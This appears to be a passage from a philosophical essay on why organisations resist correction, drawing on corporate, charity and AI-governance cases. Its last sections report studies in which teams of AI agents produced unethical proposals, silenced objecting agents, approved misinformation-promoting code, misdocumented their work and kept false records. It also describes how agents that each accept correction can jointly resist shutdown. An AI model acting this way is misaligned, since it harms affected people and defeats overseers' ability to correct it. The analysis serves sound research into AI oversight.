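A coherent A-corp would not necessarily be a group agent either. Arbel and colleagues need only a company that behaves as though it had stable goals, so their view is close to the predictive one. But if one AI holds the main key and shares control only with AIs that have the same goals, the company resembles the firm whose sole owner uses it as an instrument, with the AI in the owner's place. The case for a group agent would be stronger if the company divided control among specialised AIs with different information and goals, and its procedures still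 kept it to a common plan after any one of them was replaced.

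## How groups resist correction, and whether agency explains it

A correction is a change to a group's goals, leaders or existence made by someone entitled to make it. Suppose a judge with the necessary legal power orders the Battery Fund, the invented charity from the previous section, to close and give its money to hospitals. The fund's committee might resist this correction by using its reserve and lawyers to stop her. Organisations are hard to correct for several reasons, most of which would remain even if no group were an agent, although people often take such resistance as a sign that an organisation has a will of its own.

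### Four sources of resistance

Imagine that new owners buy a carmaker and order it to stop making diesel engines. Two years later it is still making them.

Inertia might explain why a company keeps building diesel engines, even if nobody there wants to. Its supply contracts run for another year, its planning software schedules the engines automatically, and its engineers know how to build little else.

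A group might resist correction because of some members' interests rather than because the group itself is an agent. For example, if a company's owners plan to switch from diesel engines to electric motors, the managers of the diesel plant may expect to lose their jobs, so they send the owners gloomy forecasts about electric motors and deliberately misplace the paperwork for the new production line.

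A third possibility is entrenchment, in which rules protect a goal or the people who guard it. The company's charter might require the consent of 80% of the shareholders to close the diesel plant, and the founders who wrote that rule may have died long ago.

Finally, the company itself might be acting to keep its goal. Its strategy committee concludes that the order threatens the company's long-standing aim of leading the world in diesel, so it lobbies the government for diesel subsidies and looks for a friendlier buyer. The staff carry out these plans as part of their jobs, though they would be just as well off making electric motors.

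Only this last kind of resistance needs a group agent, because the group itself must represent a threat to its goal and act on that representation. The other kinds need only habits, self-interested people, or rules that a court will enforce. For example, a will that leaves money for an annual church service can bind trustees for centuries, although the money has no beliefs or goals.

A group agent has an obvious reason to resist correction. If the carmaker's goal is to lead in diesel, few things would serve that goal worse than letting someone replace it. But an agent doesn't always resist. Pettit's table-top robot doesn't resist being switched off, because nothing in it represents its switch. A group can also have obeying its owners as one of its goals, as a well-run subsidiary does. The Battery Fund would fight the judge's order if its committee saw closure as an obstacle to cheaper batteries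 and the fund's criteria didn't require it to accept such orders.

### Changing the members and their interests

We can start to tell these explanations apart by asking whether the resistance would persist if the members and their private interests changed. Suppose the owners replace the managers of the diesel plant and promise the new ones equally good jobs elsewhere. If the gloomy forecasts stop, the old managers were protecting themselves. Without the promise, we would learn much less, because the new managers would have the same reason to save the plant.

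Persistence alone doesn't show that a group is an agent, since supply contracts and charters also outlast the people who signed them. As with the Battery Fund, we have to see what happens when circumstances change. If only inertia kept diesel production going, it would stop once the owners cancelled the contracts and rewrote the software. A company that was acting to keep its goal would look for another way to continue, perhaps by moving production to a subsidiary.

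| Source of resistance | Persists when members and their interests change? | Finds new means when blocked? | Needs a group agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | usually | no | no |
| Members' interests | no | yes, while members gain from it | no |
| Entrenched rules | yes, while someone enforces them | no | no |
| The group's own action | yes | yes | yes |

Judges face a version of this problem when a board fights a takeover, because the directors may want to protect the company or may want to keep their seats. A common defence, the poison pill, lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a set limit. As Kuipers recounts, courts normally presume that directors act in the company's best interests. In its 1985 *Unocal* decision, however, the Delaware Supreme Court required a board to show that the takeover threatened the company's policy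 or effectiveness and that its response was reasonable. The next year, in *Revlon*, the court held that once a sale is inevitable, the board must seek the highest price.

The court had to judge the reasons the directors gave, because it could not replace them and see what happened. Historical cases sometimes come closer to that experiment, though a group's members and their interests rarely change at the same time.

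### A charity that outlived its cause

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. Americans came to call it the March of Dimes, after its fundraising campaign. The foundation paid for Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved effective in a huge trial in 1955, and American polio cases fell steeply. In 1958 the foundation took up birth defects as its new cause.

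The foundation is a famous case of an organisation continuing after achieving its mission, but it isn't a clear case of resistance to correction, because nobody entitled to close it had tried to. Inertia doesn't explain why it continued, since somebody had to choose the new cause and redirect the money. The remaining explanations are that it served the interests of the staff, who had salaries, and the volunteers, who enjoyed their local chapters, or that the foundation had a goal of its own.

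Basil O'Connor, Roosevelt's former law partner, led the foundation from its founding until he died in 1972, so he was still in charge when it changed its cause. The foundation outlasted him, and his successors began a campaign against premature birth in 2003. But each new generation of staff had salaries to protect, so we can't tell from this history whether the foundation itself was trying to survive.

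If the foundation was an agent, its goal must have been broader than ending polio, because an agent that wanted only that would have had little reason to study birth defects. A more charitable explanation is that the foundation had thousands of volunteers who knew how to raise money for medical research, and dismissing them would have been wasteful.

### Fifty years of doubt about smoking

Tobacco companies resisted correction much more stubbornly. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal district judge in Washington, found that the major American cigarette companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about smoking. Their executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, after research had linked smoking to cancer. A few weeks later they promised, in a statement published in hundreds of newspapers, to support research and work with public health authorities.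 For decades, the industry's joint research body and its lobbying group maintained that the science was unsettled.

The tobacco companies' resistance survived several generations of executives. It also adapted, which inertia would not explain. The court found deception about addiction, second-hand smoke and "light" cigarettes, so the companies did more than repeat a single denial from 1954. Of the cases here, this one looks most like groups acting to protect their goals.

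Still, the executives changed while their interests stayed the same, since each generation earned its living from cigarettes. Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, provides a rough experiment because denial stopped suiting its controlling owner, Bennett LeBow. He hoped to merge Liggett with a much larger rival, and the company could not easily afford endless lawsuits. It began to settle with state governments in 1996, and the next year it publicly accepted that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive.

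Liggett's resistance therefore seems to have depended on the interests of the person who controlled it. A company such as Philip Morris, with many shareholders and no dominant owner, is harder to judge. Its managers gained from denial, but the company had also hired, trained and promoted them to increase sales. We would need to know what managers with guaranteed pensions and no shares would have done.

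Even if each company was a group agent, the conspiracy was probably not another one. The companies competed fiercely for smokers but cooperated when they had a common enemy, acting jointly as separate people can. The court called the arrangement an "enterprise", but the racketeering statute uses this word for almost any group of associates with a common purpose.

### What happens when members leave

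Large firms do not always manage to protect themselves. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, with about 85,000 people. In March 2002 American prosecutors indicted it for obstructing justice, because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron, a client that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. A jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had misinstructed the jury, but by then little of the firm remained.

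Andersen had tried to survive. It had even recruited Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to oversee reforms. But clients did not want a suspected criminal to vouch for their accounts, and each partner had a reason to leave before the others did. A partner who stayed too long might be left with a share of the firm's debts and no clients, much as the last depositor in a bank run finds no money. A firm that consists mostly of people and their reputation can't keep either by force, however firmly its procedures aim at survival. (The selection among companies that an earlier section described works on firms that do fail.)

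At OpenAI, employees got a correction reversed just by threatening to leave. A non-profit then controlled the company, and its board had the legal power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who removed him left the board.

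On Pettit's theory, a group's attitudes are those that its authorised voice expresses, and the board was OpenAI's authorised voice on whether to dismiss Altman. So if OpenAI was a group agent, it had decided to dismiss him, and it was the members who resisted correction, not OpenAI. The employees' letter was a joint action, and it succeeded because Microsoft made their threat believable.

The employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and Altman's departure might have stopped the sale. Many of them may also have trusted him, or thought that the board had explained itself badly. Knowing whether employees without valuable shares signed as readily as the rest would help separate these motives. Either way, the episode lasted less than a week and the staff hardly changed, so it gives us no reason to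 think that anything beyond the members was resisting.

### Entrenchment by design at Anthropic

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but too little support. Anthropic, a rival AI company, has set out in unusual detail who will hold legal power over it after it sells shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026) describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
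|---|---|---|
| A | the public and others, including the founders | at most 49.9% of general votes |
| F (one share) | a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including elections of directors the trust does not choose |
| T (one share) | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | certain limited matters |
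| N | mainly business partners | none, except where the law requires it |

The trust is meant to be an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

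Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic cannot dilute the founders' voting share by issuing more stock. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders' voting share ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

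According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once the founders have gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size that serve staggered three-year terms. A new shareholder majority would then need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors, instead of the one it would need if the whole board were elected every year. Even if someone who doesn't share Anthropic's mission took over the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

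The case for this structure is that an AI company may have to give up profit for safety. Suppose the directors delay a new model for six months because it behaves dangerously in tests, and the share price halves. Shareholders in an ordinary company could elect directors who would release the model, but here they could not. The founders also keep their votes when they give away their shares, and each has pledged to give away 80%, so their control doesn't depend on staying rich. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) grants that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quicker returns, but objects that it concentrates authority in a small group.

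That objection is serious because the same rules would protect a bad judgment about safety. If the founders and trustees were wrong to release a model, public shareholders could not vote them out. Most outsiders would also struggle to check the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, noted shortly before the filing that the trust agreement was not public and that the trustees choose their own successors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also calls the trust opaque. Because the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, Anthropic need not have an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, will sit on that committee.

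The trust elects most of the board, so it could in principle correct the founders. But it has no authority over strategy or daily management, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If so, the trust would be weakest in a conflict like OpenAI's, when most employees side with the founders. No class of shares can stop employees from leaving. The trust gains power once enough founders have left, though Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety.

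Entrenchment differs from the other sources of resistance because it changes who is entitled to correct the company. When a Class A shareholder loses a vote at Anthropic, the company is not ignoring a legitimate order, because the charter never gave public shareholders the power to issue one. Courts, regulators and legislators are still entitled to correct the company.

None of this requires Anthropic to be a group agent. The rules would work the same way for a company that was only a tool of its founders, as long as courts enforced them. An agent might adopt such rules to protect its goal, but so might founders who wanted to stay in charge. The founders' voting share carries no right to profits, so greed is a poor explanation for it, but a wish for control could still explain it. We would learn more from a real conflict, such as one in which directors chosen by the trust wanted to replace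 a founder.

### Teams of well-behaved AI agents

Teams of AI agents have no salaries or shares to protect, so researchers can use them to study organisations without the usual private interests. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents on 12 tasks. Its main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1, a model Anthropic had trained to follow a published set of ethical principles.

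In ten tasks, a team of AI consultants wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which American federal agencies had punished companies, so the profitable answer tended to be unethical. Each team's managers, specialists and interns, including a cost analyst and a web searcher, emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The single agent got the same request and a list of roles, and had to imagine the consultants' discussion before writing its report.

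The other two tasks involved software. In each, a project manager divided the work among coding agents, which had to get one another's approval for what they wrote. One team built a program to recommend news articles, using data in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

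The teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents. In one consulting task, a bank wanted more profit from its loans, and its best customers were poor households that kept refinancing. A single agent refused to target them and proposed financial education instead. A team proposed finding such customers by postcode, offering them repeated refinancing, and preparing paperwork to defend the practice against regulators. A shorter account, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, gives the average scores for this task on a scale from 0 to 1. The single agents scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the teams scored 0.8 and 0.35.

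Across the ten consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics on a seven-point scale. Refusals could have produced this gap, since an agent that refuses scores very well on ethics and badly on business. But when Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points.

AI models had graded the proposals, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of them without saying whether a team or a single agent had written each one. The raters had to ignore cautious wording and judge what would happen if a client followed the proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents an average of 0.72 and the teams 0.38. The AI graders' averages for the same proposals were 0.85 and 0.42. This is good evidence that the gap between single agents and teams is real, though the raters were ordinary online workers and only one person rated each proposal.

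The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. Because the work was divided, an agent forecasting revenue often never considered whom the plan would hurt. And when some agents did raise ethical concerns, others ignored their emails and then left them out of later ones. The objectors also had no veto, so if a specialist refused to help, the communications director could still write the proposal without that contribution.

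Obvious remedies, such as peer review and different team structures, did little. Reviewers in the software teams tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one case, an agent that had written a balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan that favoured misinformation. In 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, it made little difference whether the agents were arranged as hierarchies, as flat groups, around a central hub or at random. The share of agents told to ignore ethics mattered more. Shen and colleagues leave other remedies, such as agents whose only job is to monitor the rest, to future work.

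Changing the model helped more, though unevenly. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. In the news task both behaved better, but the gap stayed at 0.14. Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1. The OpenAI models mostly did not, but this was because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and teams of GPT-5-Mini often failed to send emails in the right format.

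These results come from two kinds of team and from tasks the researchers built to set profit against ethics, so they don't show that AI teams generally behave worse. The comparison also changes both the number of agents and how much each one sees, since agents in a team see less of the problem. A fairer test of the number of agents alone would give every agent the full request and let any of them stop the proposal.

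The behaviour of these teams fits a badly organised group better than a group agent defending a goal of its own. Leaving objectors off an email list looks a little like defending a goal, but nobody outside the teams tried to correct them, and we can explain the emails by supposing that busy agents stopped writing to colleagues who didn't help with their tasks. The pattern persisted across repeated runs with fresh copies of the same model, and it mostly disappeared in two of the three settings when the model changed. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes another experiment, in which a team of agents drifted into keeping false records while a single agent in the same scenario did not. Its author guesses that agents stick to their own accounts of events and that later agents don't go beyond their assigned jobs, which would make the drift a case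 of inertia.

A group can also be hard to stop even when every member obeys. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents who each accept correction can together resist it. An invented case shows how this might happen. Three programs keep a website running, and each stops when an operator tells it to. Each also restarts any of the others that has stopped, because its job is to keep the site up. The operator stops one program, and a second restarts it. She then stops the second, and the third restarts it. No program has disobeyed, but the site stays up until she stops all three at once.

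Anderson mentions that we could treat a misbehaving swarm of AI agents as an agent itself, or say that contact with the swarm makes each member worse. We could test these explanations by moving members to a new group. If they still misbehave there, the swarm has changed them. If they behave well while their replacements in the old group start to misbehave, the cause is something about how the old group works. The three programs would pass this test without having a group goal, so we would also have to check whether the swarm found new methods after someone blocked the old ones.

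### What keeps a group correctable

Since most resistance doesn't come from group agency, we can't make an organisation correctable just by showing that it isn't an agent. It helps more if an outsider controls what the organisation needs, above all its money and its charter. That control works best when it can be applied in small steps. Prosecutors could destroy Arthur Andersen but had no comparably quick way to reform it, and an authority whose only option is that drastic may hesitate to use it. Whoever holds the control must also be hard for the organisation to influence, since companies, as Kuipers observes, respond to threats by trying to sway how people vote. Delay can also protect companies. Judge Kessler ordered the tobacco companies in 2006 to publish statements correcting their claims, but litigation kept the first ones from appearing in newspapers until November 2017.

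A harmful order is harder to carry out when members can refuse it. But OpenAI's employees used the same power to defeat their own board, and no law could sensibly forbid people to resign. Refusal is a better safeguard when members don't all gain from the same outcome. It also has to reach someone who can act on it, and in the AI consulting teams, colleagues could stop reading what the objectors wrote.

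Outsiders also need records they can read. Judge Kessler relied heavily on the tobacco companies' internal documents, which earlier lawsuits had forced them to disclose, and prosecutors charged Andersen with destroying records. Official statements of purpose are much less useful because they may not match what the group does. In one run of the news task, the AI team's documentation included a promise to minimise misinformation, but another agent had written code that moved misleading articles up the ranking. False stories made up 88% of the team's top fifty recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent.
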